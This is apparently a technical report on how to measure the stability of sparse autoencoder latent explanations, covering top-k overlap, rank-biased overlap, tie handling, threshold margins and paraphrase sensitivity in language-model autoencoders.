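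We can roughly estimate real densities from measurements by Huang and colleagues, who trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with active budgets of 32, 64 and 128. The last selected score and the first rejected one were less than 0.01 apart on 10%, 27% and 54% of inputs, respectively. If scores near the cutoff are scattered at random, these shares imply about 11, 31 and 78 latents per unit of score. Dividing by the active budget gives 0.33, 0.49 and 0.61, so for the same s, the lost share of the list would nearly double from the smallest budget to the largest.

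Widening the autoencoder had no such effect. On Gemma 2 9B, with the budget fixed at 64, the share of inputs with a gap below 0.01 was 18.5% for 16,384 latents and 18.6% for 65,536. An exponential tail would produce this result, because adding latents moves the line up without changing d/k, but it would not produce the increase with the budget. The autoencoders were all trained separately, and their scores may differ in scale and in how far an edit moves them, so the figures do not show the overlap curve for any single autoencoder.

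### Where the estimate fails

Scores do not move independently, because they all come from the same activation vector and the scores of latents with similar encoder directions move together. If every score near the line drops by the same amount, the line drops too and the top-k list does not change. The s in the formula should therefore measure how far scores move relative to one another. If the movements of any two scores have a correlation of 0.75, s should be half the standard deviation of a single score's movement. JumpReLU's thresholds are fixed, so a shared drop can remove many latents from its active set at once.

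The assumption of a normal distribution matters less. The term 0.4 × s is half the average size of a movement, which is also the right number for any other symmetric distribution, provided the density is roughly constant over the distances that scores move. An edit that removes a concept breaks this condition, since it can send a few latents from the top of the list to zero. The formula doesn't account for these losses, which are unrelated to crowding.

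The value of s may also differ between strong and weak latents. If every score changes by about 10%, a heavy tail with α = 1.5 gives an overlap of about 0.94 at every k, because the lower scores are closer together but also change less. So a flat curve doesn't prove that the tail is exponential.

The estimate is an average over many inputs. At k = 4, the overlap for a single pair of inputs can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

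### A short list that a person would read

One way to choose k is by the number of items a reader will look at. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses k = 3 for this reason. The study explained each prediction five times with the same model and input, each time drawing a new sample of the background data that SHAP uses to fill in missing features, and compared all ten pairs of explanations. For a neural network designed for tables, the top three features differed in 28% of pairs on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, and in 24%, 30% and 49% of pairs on the other three datasets.

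But the distance between the attribution values almost never exceeded the study's limit. The top three can change despite small distances when features have similar attributions, as they did for one applicant whom the model rated a bad risk with probability 0.94. The four features with the highest median attributions had medians between 0.038 and 0.055, but each varied by at least 0.037 over the five runs. The top three differed in all ten pairs of runs, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. This applicant was an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four runs.

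However, the study set a stricter limit for the top three features than for distance. Replacing one of the three was enough to exceed the first limit, while the distance limit was roughly the distance between two random divisions of a fixed total among the features. On Give Me Some Credit, the dataset with the 49% figure, the distance limit is about 0.125 by the study's formula. Explanations there differed from one computed with all the background data by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average. Part of the contrast between stable values and unstable lists therefore comes from where the study set its limits. The lists on this dataset would still count as unstable under a looser limit, since even the top feature differed in 43% of pairs.

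The study also varied k. On German Credit, averaged over four ways of sampling the background data, the share of pairs with any change in the list rose from 14.3% at k = 2 to 25.9% at k = 3, 35.8% at k = 4 and 45.7% at k = 5. Average overlap would barely depend on k if each change replaced only one feature, with values of 0.93, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.91. These are upper limits, because some changes may have replaced more than one feature. The number of crossings grew roughly in proportion to k, as it would with an exponential tail.

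A further test on medical data is closer to the sparse autoencoder case, because each explanation had only 10 nonzero features out of 278. The top feature was the same in 62–66% of pairs of runs, but the full lists of ten had an overlap of only about 0.5. In 64–78% of the pairs with different top threes, a feature from one run's top three was missing from the other run's nonzero features, so many of the changes were not swaps between closely ranked features.

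A small fixed k keeps lists from different autoencoders the same length. But when two latents swap places across the cutoff, the overlap falls by 1/k, so at k = 3 a single pair with close scores can lower it by a third. On some inputs, k may also exceed the number of active latents.

### The size of the active set, or a share of the activation

Setting k to the number of active latents includes every active latent in the list. The list then ends at the autoencoder's own cutoff, even if many latents have similar scores there, and denser autoencoders get longer lists. Comparing an autoencoder that has 32 active latents with one that has 128 therefore changes k as well as the autoencoder.

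The value of k also has to come from a particular input. Read literally, Li and colleagues' definition takes k from the unrelated target text, even for attacks that only push a text away from its original latents.

A third option is to take the top latents until they reach a fixed share of the total activation. For A to D, with activations of 9.0, 6.0, 4.0 and 2.1, the top two hold 71% of the total and the top three 90%. An 80% rule would therefore give k = 3 and an overlap of 1.0 after the edit, while a 95% rule would give k = 4 and an overlap of 0.75. The list length adapts to the input. With activations of 9.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, the 80% rule keeps only the first latent. However, the rule doesn't take gaps between activations into account, so the cutoff can still fall between two nearly equal ones. Since the edited input may need a different number of latents to reach the same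 share, the researcher should fix k using the original input.

### Active sets of different sizes

Under ReLU or JumpReLU, an edit can change the number of active latents. Suppose the number rises from 50 to 80, and 40 latents are active both before and after the edit. The shared latents are then 80% of the first set and 50% of the second. Even if all 50 original latents had stayed active, they would be only 62.5% of the second set, so dividing by the larger set keeps the score below 100% even when no latents are lost.

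Cutting both lists to the smaller size, 50, gives ordinary top-k overlap. But some of the 40 shared latents may rank below 50th after the edit, and these would count as lost although they are still active. Cutting at 80 would pad the first list with inactive latents. Reporting both shares, as Bolik and colleagues do in their test on a toy model, avoids having to choose a cutoff.

### Plotting overlap against k

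Researchers who have both full rankings can compute the overlap at every k instead of picking one. The table compares the original edit, in which D fell from fourth place to sixth, with one that moves A from first place to last and keeps the other latents in the same order.

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D falls to sixth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
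| A falls to last | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The two edits have the same overlap at k = 4 and k = 5, but their full curves are very different. A short dip means that latents with similar scores swapped ranks, while a drop that starts at small k and persists as k grows means that a strong latent fell far down the ranking. Every curve reaches 1 once k covers all the latents, so a rise at large k is little evidence of stability. The overlap between unrelated inputs also varies with k and belongs on the same plot.

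The simplest summary of the curve is average overlap, which *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets* (2025) defines as the unweighted mean of the overlaps at all depths. It is 0.94 for the first edit and 0.68 for the second.

### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced a weighted mean that emphasizes the top of the list. They designed it for search results, where two engines may return different documents and nobody sees the full rankings. If overlap(k) is the top-k overlap at depth k, rank-biased overlap is

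RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(k−1) × overlap(k)

where the sum runs over all depths from 1 upwards and p is a number between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes p as the probability that a reader who has reached one rank goes on to the next. RBO is then the average overlap at the depth where such a reader stops, and the average stopping depth is 1/(1 − p), or ten ranks for p = 0.9.

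For the two edits in the table, if the lists agree from the eighth place on:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| D falls to sixth | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A falls to last | 0.31 | 0.78 |

RBO distinguishes the edits at both values of p, but it depends on p as top-k overlap depends on k. Swapping the first two latents lowers RBO by exactly 1 − p, which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 0.9, even if their scores are almost equal. *Faking feature importance* (2022) likewise warns that RBO is sensitive to swaps near the top when p is small. The choice of p matters unless the overlap is the same at every depth, as with an exponential tail.

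Researchers often choose p by how much of the weight it puts on the first few ranks. In *Unsupervised Word Polysemy Quantification with Multiresolution Grids of Contextual Embeddings* (2020), p = 0.98 puts 86% of the weight on the top 50. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) aims for 86% on the top five, which requires p = 0.8. Both values fit the rule p = 1 − 1/K, which puts about 86% of the weight on the top K ranks. The SHAP study uses this rule with K equal to the total number of features, so its RBO covers the entire ranking and is less sensitive to changes in the top three.

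RBO can compare lists of different lengths, which suits JumpReLU's active sets, but a short list leaves part of the sum unknown. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower score, which counts only the matches found so far, and an upper score, which assumes the best possible continuation. By the paper's formula, two identical lists of five latents have a lower score of just 0.67 at p = 0.9, so software that returns this number would make a perfectly stable explanation look unstable. A third score, between these two bounds, extrapolates from the visible ranks. Researchers typically report this one, according to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024).

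## How do ties and zeros change the score?

A sparse autoencoder's code is zero for nearly every latent, whereas a saliency map usually has a different value at nearly every pixel, which gives the pixels a definite order. In the Pythia-70M autoencoders, 16 of 32,768 latents are active, so the other 99.95% tie for last place. A rank correlation over the whole code therefore depends on how the formula treats ties, and a top-k list longer than the active set depends on which tied latents the software adds.

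### Midranks and tau-b

The usual way to handle ties is to give each tied item its midrank, the average of the places the tied group fills. Suppose TopK keeps four of the eight latents: A, B, C and D before the edit, and A, B, C and E after it. The four latents at zero fill places 5 to 8, so each gets a rank of 6.5.

| Latent | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
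| Midrank before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Midrank after | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Spearman's rho, the Pearson correlation between the two rows, is 0.83. SciPy, a statistics library for Python, uses midranks by default, but its "ordinal" option breaks ties by storage order. Using that option would raise rho to 0.98, or lower it to 0.62 if the latents were stored in reverse order.

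The formula for rho based on squared rank differences is not exact when there are ties. Here it gives 0.85, which is close enough to the correct value that the error could go unnoticed. But for two inputs that each activate 32 of an autoencoder's 16,384 latents, with none in common, the formula gives 0.994, while the Pearson correlation of the midranks is −0.002.

For Kendall's tau, the usual correction is tau-b, which SciPy defines as

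τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T)(C + D + U))

C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T is the number of pairs tied only in the first list, and U is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both lists are excluded. In the example, C is 18 and D is 1, the discordant pair being items D and E. Item E ties with F, G and H only before the edit, so T is 3. Item D ties with them only after the edit, so U is also 3. Tau-b is 17/22 = 0.77.

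The alternative is to average the coefficient over all possible ways of breaking the ties. Statisticians had proposed both treatments for rho by 1940, and Kendall explained when each is preferable in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (1945). Corsi and Urbano explain that averaging suits a comparison with a reference ranking, and the correction suits two rankings of equal standing, as in a stability test. Averaging would also be useless on a full code, because random tie-breaking shuffles thousands of zeros. With 32 active latents out of 16,384, two identical codes would have an average rho of 0.006 and an average tau of 0.004. SciPy computes tau-b by default.

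### The choice of latents changes the result

Researchers also have to decide which latents to correlate. The same edit gives these results:

| Latents compared | Rho | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, by encoder score | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| All eight, by activation | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Active on either input (A to E) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Active on both inputs (A to C) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row correctly shows that A, B and C kept their order, but a correlation over only the latents that stayed active leaves out those that became inactive. An edit that replaced all but two latents would still score 1.0 if those two kept their order.

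Computing the correlation over latents active on either input includes those active on only one, but it changes what a score of zero means. If two inputs each activate 32 latents and share none, rho over the 64 latents is −0.86 and tau-b is −0.67. The scores are negative because every latent active on one input ties for last place on the other, even though the order within each list has not reversed. Over all 16,384 latents, both correlations would be −0.002, and over the latents active on both inputs they would be undefined.

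### In a wide autoencoder, both correlations turn into overlap

The following derivation is original to this report. Suppose an autoencoder has m latents, each of two inputs activates q of them, and s latents are active on both inputs. Let m grow while q stays fixed.

For tau-b, the pairs that have an order in one list consist of q(q − 1)/2 pairs of active latents and q(m − q) pairs of an active latent with an inactive one. In a wide autoencoder almost all are of the second kind, so each factor under the square root is about qm. Almost all the concordant pairs match a latent active on both inputs with one inactive on both, and there are about sm of those. So

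τ_b ≈ sm / qm = s/q

For rho, subtract the average rank, (m + 1)/2, from every midrank. An active latent ends up near −m/2 and an inactive one at exactly q/2. The s shared latents each add about m²/4 to the sum of products, and everything else grows only in proportion to m. The sum of squares for each list is about qm²/4, so

ρ ≈ (sm²/4) / (qm²/4) = s/q

As more latents that stay at zero are added, both correlations approach the overlap of the active sets, which is 0.75 here. With the original eight latents, rho is 0.83 and tau-b is 0.77. Adding 92 latents that stay at zero lowers them to 0.755 and 0.751. If the active latents were also tied with one another, both coefficients would exactly equal Kuncheva's index, which is the overlap corrected for the amount expected between random lists.

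The order of the active latents barely affects rank correlation computed over full codes. If an edit keeps all 32 active latents of a 16,384-latent autoencoder but reverses their order, rho is 0.999997 and tau-b is 0.998. A study that reports this correlation alongside overlap has therefore measured much the same thing twice, so close agreement between them is not extra evidence.

If the active sets have different sizes, q₁ and q₂, the limit is s/√(q₁q₂). In the earlier example, with 50 latents active before an edit, 80 after it and 40 in common, the limit is 0.63.

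Signed attributions have a different limit, because negative values rank below the thousands of zeros. A shared latent raises the correlation if it keeps its sign and lowers it if its sign changes. If four latents keep nonzero attributions but one changes sign, both correlations approach (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, whereas ranking by absolute value would give 1.0.

### Encoder scores bring in the inactive latents

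Ranking latents by their encoder scores, before the selection rule applies, removes nearly all the ties. But the result then depends mostly on the inactive latents. With 32 active latents out of 16,384, 99.6% of the pairs in Kendall's tau consist of two inactive latents.

The score can then be too high or too low. Swapping the top 16 latents with the next 16, as described earlier, leaves rho at almost exactly 1. If an edit instead keeps the active latents in the same order at the top and randomly shuffles all the others, tau averages 0.004 and rho averages 0.006, even though the list a reader sees has not changed. Real encoder scores would not shuffle completely, but even a partial shuffle lowers both correlations without changing the explanation.

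### Lists longer than the active set

Top-k overlap avoids these problems as long as k does not exceed the number of active latents. When k is larger, the list has to include latents tied at zero, so the overlap depends on how those ties are broken. With four of the eight latents active and k = 6, filling the last two places in alphabetical order adds E and F before the edit and D and F after it, so both lists contain A to F and the overlap is 1.0. Filling from the end of the alphabet adds G and H both times, and the overlap is 0.83. Filling the places at random gives an average overlap of 0.79.

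The effect can be larger in a real autoencoder. Suppose two texts each activate 20 latents, 10 of which they share, and k is 32. If the software fills the 12 empty places in each list with the lowest-numbered latents, all inactive on both texts, the overlap is 22/32 = 0.69. Random filling gives about 10/32 = 0.31. The overlap between the active sets is 10/20 = 0.50. Corsi and Urbano found the same bias in search results, where breaking ties by document number inflated the similarity because tied documents appeared in the same order in both rankings.

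Even with a TopK autoencoder and k set to its active budget, the top k can include inactive latents, because a selected latent with a negative encoder score is set to zero. Huang and colleagues found that a substantial share of the rare latents pushed out of the selected set by a paraphrase had scores of zero or below on the original text. Comparing selected sets instead of active sets would count these latents as lost, even though they were already inactive.

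Some TopK implementations leave negative scores unchanged instead of setting them to zero. In example code by Sam Stevens, a latent selected with a score of −0.3 has an activation of −0.3. Unselected latents have an activation of zero, so sorting by activation ranks the selected latent below all of them, even though its encoder score was at least as high as theirs.

Common software libraries break ties differently:

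- JAX and TensorFlow put the lower-numbered item first. Their results are repeatable but have the bias described above.
- PyTorch's *torch.topk* does not guarantee which tied items it returns, and the choice may vary from one call to the next.
- NVIDIA's *Top-K*, the documentation for a set of graphics-card routines, gives an example with the values 10, 8, 8, 8, 6 and 5 and three places to fill. Two runs on the same input can return different pairs of 8s. NVIDIA plans to favour lower-numbered items by default, but so far offers only the faster mode without that guarantee.

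Ending each list at its last nonzero latent avoids the filling problem. Active latents can still tie at the cutoff, and how often they do depends on numerical precision. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. For an active budget of 32, the density estimated earlier was about 11 latents per unit of score. At that density, with a cutoff between 1 and 2, the last selected and first rejected scores would round to the same number on about 4% of inputs. For a budget of 128 and a cutoff between 0.25 and 0.5, where the format is finer but the latents are denser, it would be about 7%. In 32-bit precision, both rates would be well under one in 10,000.

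A tie of this kind usually affects only one latent, so at a budget of 32 it changes the overlap by about 0.03. Running the unedited text twice would reveal tie-breaking that varies between runs, but it would miss the effect of a library that always picks the lower-numbered latent.

### Distances that ignore the rest of the dictionary

*Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) adapted Kendall's and Spearman's measures to lists that contain only the top k items. Fagin and colleagues had search engines in mind, where nobody knows the full set of pages. Their distances use only the items that appear on at least one of the two lists, so the distances do not depend on the autoencoder's width.

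The Kendall version goes through every pair of these items and adds a penalty:

1. If both items are on both lists, the penalty is 0 for the same order and 1 for opposite orders.
2. If both are on one list and only one of them is on the other, the one on both lists should rank higher. The penalty is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
3. If each item is on a different list, the penalty is 1.
4. If both are on one list and neither is on the other, the second list doesn't reveal their order. The penalty is a number p that the researcher chooses, usually 0 or 1/2.

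(This p is unrelated to the one in rank-biased overlap.)

In the running example, the lists are A, B, C, D and A, B, C, E. Only the pair D–E has a penalty, so the distance is 1. If the edit silences A instead, the lists are A, B, C, D and B, C, D, E. Each of the four pairs containing A now has a penalty, so the distance is 4. With p = 0, the largest possible distance is 16. Top-k overlap is 0.75 for both edits.

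A simpler version puts every missing item in place k + 1 and adds up the rank differences. This distance is 2 when D drops out and 8 when A does, out of a possible 20. Unlike the Kendall version, it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two lists is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. The Kendall version violates this for the lists A, B; A, C; and C, D. Its distance is 1 between the first and second lists and 2 between the second and third, but at least 4 between the first and third.

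Fagin and colleagues prove that the two versions are within constant multiples of each other for every k. Raising p from 0 to 1/2 increases the Kendall distance by at most 50%. These choices therefore matter less than the choice of which latents to correlate.

They also suggest that a good distance should put a reversed list about halfway between an identical list and one with no items in common. The Kendall distance with p = 0 does this for long lists. The definitions assume lists of equal length, but the active sets of ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders often differ in size.

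### Ties in rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap, the weighted average of the overlaps at every depth, has the same problem once the depth passes the last active latent. Corsi and Urbano define three variants, which differ in how they count a group of tied items that extends past the current depth:

- The w-variant puts the whole group at its top place, so all of it counts at once.
- The a-variant averages over all ways of breaking the ties.
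- The b-variant uses the same average but divides by the amount of overlap that the ties leave measurable, so a ranking always scores 1 against itself.

Four of the eight latents are active, so the zeros fill places 5 to 8. At depth 6, the list includes two of those four places, so the a- and b-variants count each inactive latent as half present. Multiplying each latent's values in the two rankings and adding the products gives 4.75. Dividing this sum by the depth, 6, gives 0.79 for the a-variant. Dividing it by 5, which is the sum when either ranking is compared with itself, gives 0.95 for the b-variant. In the w-variant, all eight latents are already on both lists, so the agreement is 1.0.

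The differences are much larger in a wide autoencoder. The table gives approximate scores for 32 active latents out of 16,384, with p = 0.98:

| Variant | No active latents in common | Identical codes |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| b | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Corsi and Urbano recommend the w-variant when tied items are equal, and one of the others when a tie hides an unknown order. Latents at zero could fit either description. The encoder gave them different scores before the selection rule set them to zero, but a reader of the explanation sees them all as equally absent. The results in the table support using the b-variant in both cases, because the w-variant counts thousands of shared absences as agreement and the a-variant lowers the score of a perfectly stable code. Leaving out the zeros and extrapolating from the active latents gives nearly the same result as the b-variant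 if both active sets are the same size.

How much this matters depends on p. At p = 0.9, the w-variant would assign a score of only 0.03 to the two codes with nothing in common, because ranks beyond the 32nd have little weight. Corsi and Urbano compared 9,256 pairs of search rankings that contained ties. The treatment of ties changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons and by more than 0.1 in about 4%. The differences were largest when most items tied or the ties were near the top.

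## How much of the instability comes from latents near the threshold?

Latents that start close to the threshold account for much of the instability. In a test on Gemma 2 9B, the quarter of active latents nearest their thresholds made up 56% of the latents that paraphrases switched off. In TopK autoencoders, most of the numerical change in the code also comes from latents that cross the cutoff. But in the only experiment on this question, these crossings had little relation to how the model's output changed.

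### The margin under each selection rule

A latent's margin is the distance between its encoder score and the value at which it would enter or leave the active set if all other scores stayed the same. Active latents have positive margins and inactive ones negative margins. Karl Li gives a formula for each rule:

- Under ReLU, the margin is the encoder score itself.
- Under JumpReLU, it is the encoder score minus the latent's own threshold.
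- Under TopK, it depends on the competition. A selected latent's margin is its score minus the highest unselected score. An unselected latent's margin is its score minus the lowest selected score. If the competing score is negative, zero takes its place, because a latent with a negative score is inactive anyway.

In the example with eight latents, D scores 2.1 and E scores 2.0. With an active budget of four, D's margin is 0.1 and E's is −0.1. Under ReLU, both would be active, with margins of 2.1 and 2.0, and D's score would have to fall about twenty times as far before D switched off.

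The rules also differ in how much a latent's activation changes when it crosses the threshold. Under ReLU, activation grows smoothly from zero, so a latent whose score rises from −0.1 to 0.1 goes from an activation of 0 to 0.1. Under TopK, a latent has to reach the cutoff to enter, which is usually well above zero. When the edit raises E's score from 2.0 to 2.2, E's activation jumps from 0 to 2.2. Li proves that such a jump is unavoidable. If no score moves by more than r, the cutoff can fall by at most r, so an entering latent's activation is at least the old cutoff minus r. JumpReLU latents also jump, from zero to their own threshold.

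### Removing one latent changes the next layer's list

Li studied crossings by intervening inside the model instead of editing its input text. The experiment set one active latent at one layer to zero, ran the next block of the model and checked which latents were then active at the following layer. It repeated this for every active latent at 512 token positions, on five public pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models.

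Removing a single latent changed the next layer's active set in 74–89% of cases, and reducing its activation by a tenth changed the set in 19–25%. Such small changes can alter the set because the best unselected latent typically scores just below the cutoff. The median gap was between 0.008 and 0.018, and the cutoff was 6–15% of the largest score.

These changes are modest when measured by top-k overlap. Li reduced each latent's activation by 10%, by 50% and to zero on the main pair, which has an active budget of 16. Across these 24,576 interventions, 26,520 latents entered the active set, about one per intervention, which gives an average overlap of about 0.93.

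When a removal changed the active set, the entering and leaving latents accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in the code on average. Their activations typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as their encoder scores. On a ReLU pair, 69% of removals pushed some latent across zero, but the crossing latents accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU autoencoders had a different training setup, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a difference in this direction is expected from the selection rules. For a TopK autoencoder, a distance between two codes can therefore depend on crossings as heavily as an overlap score does, even though the distance uses the activations.

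Li also tested how well one can predict the crossings. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each encoder score at the next layer will change. It adds these estimated changes only to latents that were already active, so no latent can enter the active set or drop to zero. Li's "margin graph" adds the estimated changes to every latent's score and reapplies the TopK rule. The error of each prediction is its distance from the true change divided by the size of the true change, so a prediction of no change has an error of 1. For removals on the main pair, the median error was 0.739 for the attribution graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. On the ReLU pair, the errors were 0.075 and 0.022. The attribution graph's error was lower on this pair because there were few jumps to miss.

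Reapplying the rule works because the cutoff moves with the scores. A version that compared the predicted scores with the old cutoff had an error of 0.516 across all three intervention sizes, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph.

Closeness to the cutoff is only part of what decides which latents cross. Li gave several simple predictors the true number of entering latents and asked which ones they were:

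| Predictor | Entering latents found | Leaving latents found |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance from the cutoff | 43% | 55% |
| Largest predicted change in score | 3% | 36% |
| Predicted score after the change | 85% | 95% |

The latents whose scores rise most almost never enter the top k, presumably because they start too far below the cutoff. Latents leave the top k for more varied reasons, and a large fall in score predicts fairly well on its own which ones will leave.

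These results may not carry over to text edits, because an edit changes many latents together. When Li removed all 16 active latents at once, the gradient-based estimates became poor, and the margin graph's error (0.670) was slightly higher than the attribution graph's (0.631).

### Large changes in the code, small changes in the output

A better prediction of the code should give a better prediction of what the model does next. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", and measured the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. For each intervention at layer 3, Li took a predicted code for layer 4, decoded it, wrote the result into the model and compared the change in output with the true change. Li kept the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct at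 its value from before the intervention.

The table gives the mean error over the 4,893 interventions that had a noticeable effect:

| Code written into the model | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| The same, plus randomly chosen entering latents | 0.185 |
| The original code, unchanged | 0.237 |
| The exact code after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

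The output was less accurate with the more accurate code, and even the exact code did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. In the swap of D for E, no encoder score moved by more than 0.2, but the swap alone moves the reconstruction by √(2.1² + 2.2²) = 3.0 if their decoder directions are at right angles. If the model's activation vector has moved much less than that, the unreconstructed part must have changed in a way that cancels most of the difference. Li's test kept that part fixed, so the excess stayed in the output. On the public TopK pairs, the decoded change from crossings was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the entire change in the activation vector.

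The entering latents accounted for 8% of the intervention's effect on the output. Much of the turnover at a TopK cutoff may therefore reflect the selection rule more than any change in what the model computes. I consider this a plausible hypothesis for now, since the evidence comes from one task and one pair of autoencoders on a very small model. Keeping the unreconstructed part fixed also distorts the measured effect of any entering latent.

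### Which latents do paraphrases remove?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested the effect of actual changes of wording in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. To measure a latent's sensitivity, they generated texts similar to those that activate it and checked whether it was active on them too. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning and still fail to activate on many texts that fit it.

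Huang and colleagues adapted the measure to paraphrases, so a latent's sensitivity is the probability that it stays active when a text that activates it is reworded. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning had survived. To separate the effect of the autoencoder's width from that of its active budget, they trained every combination of three widths and three budgets, with three random starting points each:

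| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Sensitivity of rare latents | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Sensitivity of rare latents | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

A larger budget clearly lowered sensitivity, while width made almost no difference. This fits the crossing estimate, since scores lie closer together around the cutoff when the budget is larger. The larger budget also improved reconstruction, reducing the error from 1.35 to 0.89 at the greatest width.

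A budget of 128 admits the latents ranked 33 to 128, which a budget of 32 leaves out. These weaker latents could lower the average by themselves, so the result doesn't show that any particular latent became less stable. The absolute values are also uncertain. For the widest autoencoder with a budget of 128, Huang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.585 in their main comparison and 0.454 in an appendix, apparently from the same procedure.

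They then tested whether a latent's margin on the original text predicts whether it drops out on the paraphrase. They sorted the selected latents by margin into eight groups of equal size. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group. The AUROC was 0.728, meaning a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a 72.8% chance of having a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that survived. At six other layers, the AUROC was between 0.747 and 0.850.

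The 94.1% figure is probably too high. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the study's 295 pairs of texts. That suggests they include every selected latent, even those with negative scores, which were never active and would usually count as lost. The drop rates of the eight groups would also imply an AUROC of about 0.90, so the reported 0.728 must come from a different set of cases.

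Many of the lost latents probably stayed among the selected 128 but became inactive because their scores fell to zero or below, not because competitors displaced them. In the fourth group, 67.7% of latents dropped out, yet the group's mean rank on the paraphrase was 99, well within the budget of 128. If all the lost latents had fallen out of the top 128, the survivors' mean rank would have to be 37 or better, which is unlikely given that the group's mean rank on the original text was about 72.

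Within one text, the margin of every latent a TopK autoencoder selects is its score minus the same number, so ranking these latents by margin is the same as ranking them by activation. The finding that latents with small margins drop out more often therefore also means that weakly active latents drop out more often, which further limits what the margin can explain.

### A cleaner test with fixed thresholds

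JumpReLU avoids some of these problems, because no competitor can push a latent out. Huang and colleagues tested a public JumpReLU autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B on 148 pairs of texts. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Margin on the original text | Share of active latents | Dropped out | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.196 | 10% | 61.8% | 26% |
| 0.196 to 0.546 | 15% | 48.5% | 30% |
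| 0.546 to 1.411 | 25% | 28.6% | 30% |
| 1.411 to 3.131 | 25% | 11.3% | 12% |
| 3.131 to 7.584 | 15% | 3.8% | 2% |
| Over 7.584 | 10% | 1.5% | 1% |

Overall, 24% of the active latents dropped out. The quarter with margins under 0.546 accounted for 56% of those that dropped out, while the half farthest from their thresholds accounted for only 15%.

If scores were as likely to rise as to fall, at most about half of the latents just above their thresholds would drop out. The actual share was higher, and average scores fell in all six groups, by about 0.4 in each of the four nearest the threshold. Part of this fall is a selection effect, because the sample includes only latents that scored high enough on the original text, and some of those scores were high by chance. Selecting latents on the paraphrases and rescoring them on the originals would probably show a similar fall, and comparing the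 two falls would help separate the selection effect from any real difference between the two kinds of text.

### Training a more stable order

Huang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, which they call pairwise rank stabilization. It works on pairs of a text and its paraphrase:

1. Find the latents that are active on the original text.
2. On the paraphrase, find the eight latents ranked just below the cutoff, and combine their scores into a single value B, an average that leans towards the highest of them.
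3. Penalize each latent from step 1 whose score on the paraphrase is not at least 0.01 above B.

The penalty for one latent is

max(0, 0.01 − (its score on the paraphrase − B))

and training adds a small multiple of its average to the usual reconstruction error. The table compares this method with two of the alternatives they tried:

| Training method | Sensitivity of rare latents | Inputs with a gap under 0.01 at the cutoff | Reconstruction error |
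|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 |
| Reward matching active sets | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 |
| Widen the gap at the cutoff | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 |
| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 |

Huang and colleagues had chosen the method's settings on these same texts. On 1,712 new pairs the gain was smaller, from 0.467 to 0.555, or 8.8 percentage points. Some of this gain may come from latents that are now active on more texts in general, as the comparison with mismatched paraphrases suggested.

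The row for widening the gap is the most informative. Widening the gap halved the number of crowded inputs, which should have raised sensitivity if crowding at the cutoff were the whole problem, but sensitivity fell by almost 16 points. This was not a clean test, because reconstruction also became four times worse. Rank stabilization raised sensitivity without changing the crowding. Instability depends on how far a paraphrase moves the scores relative to the gaps between them, and training can reduce that movement without widening the gaps.

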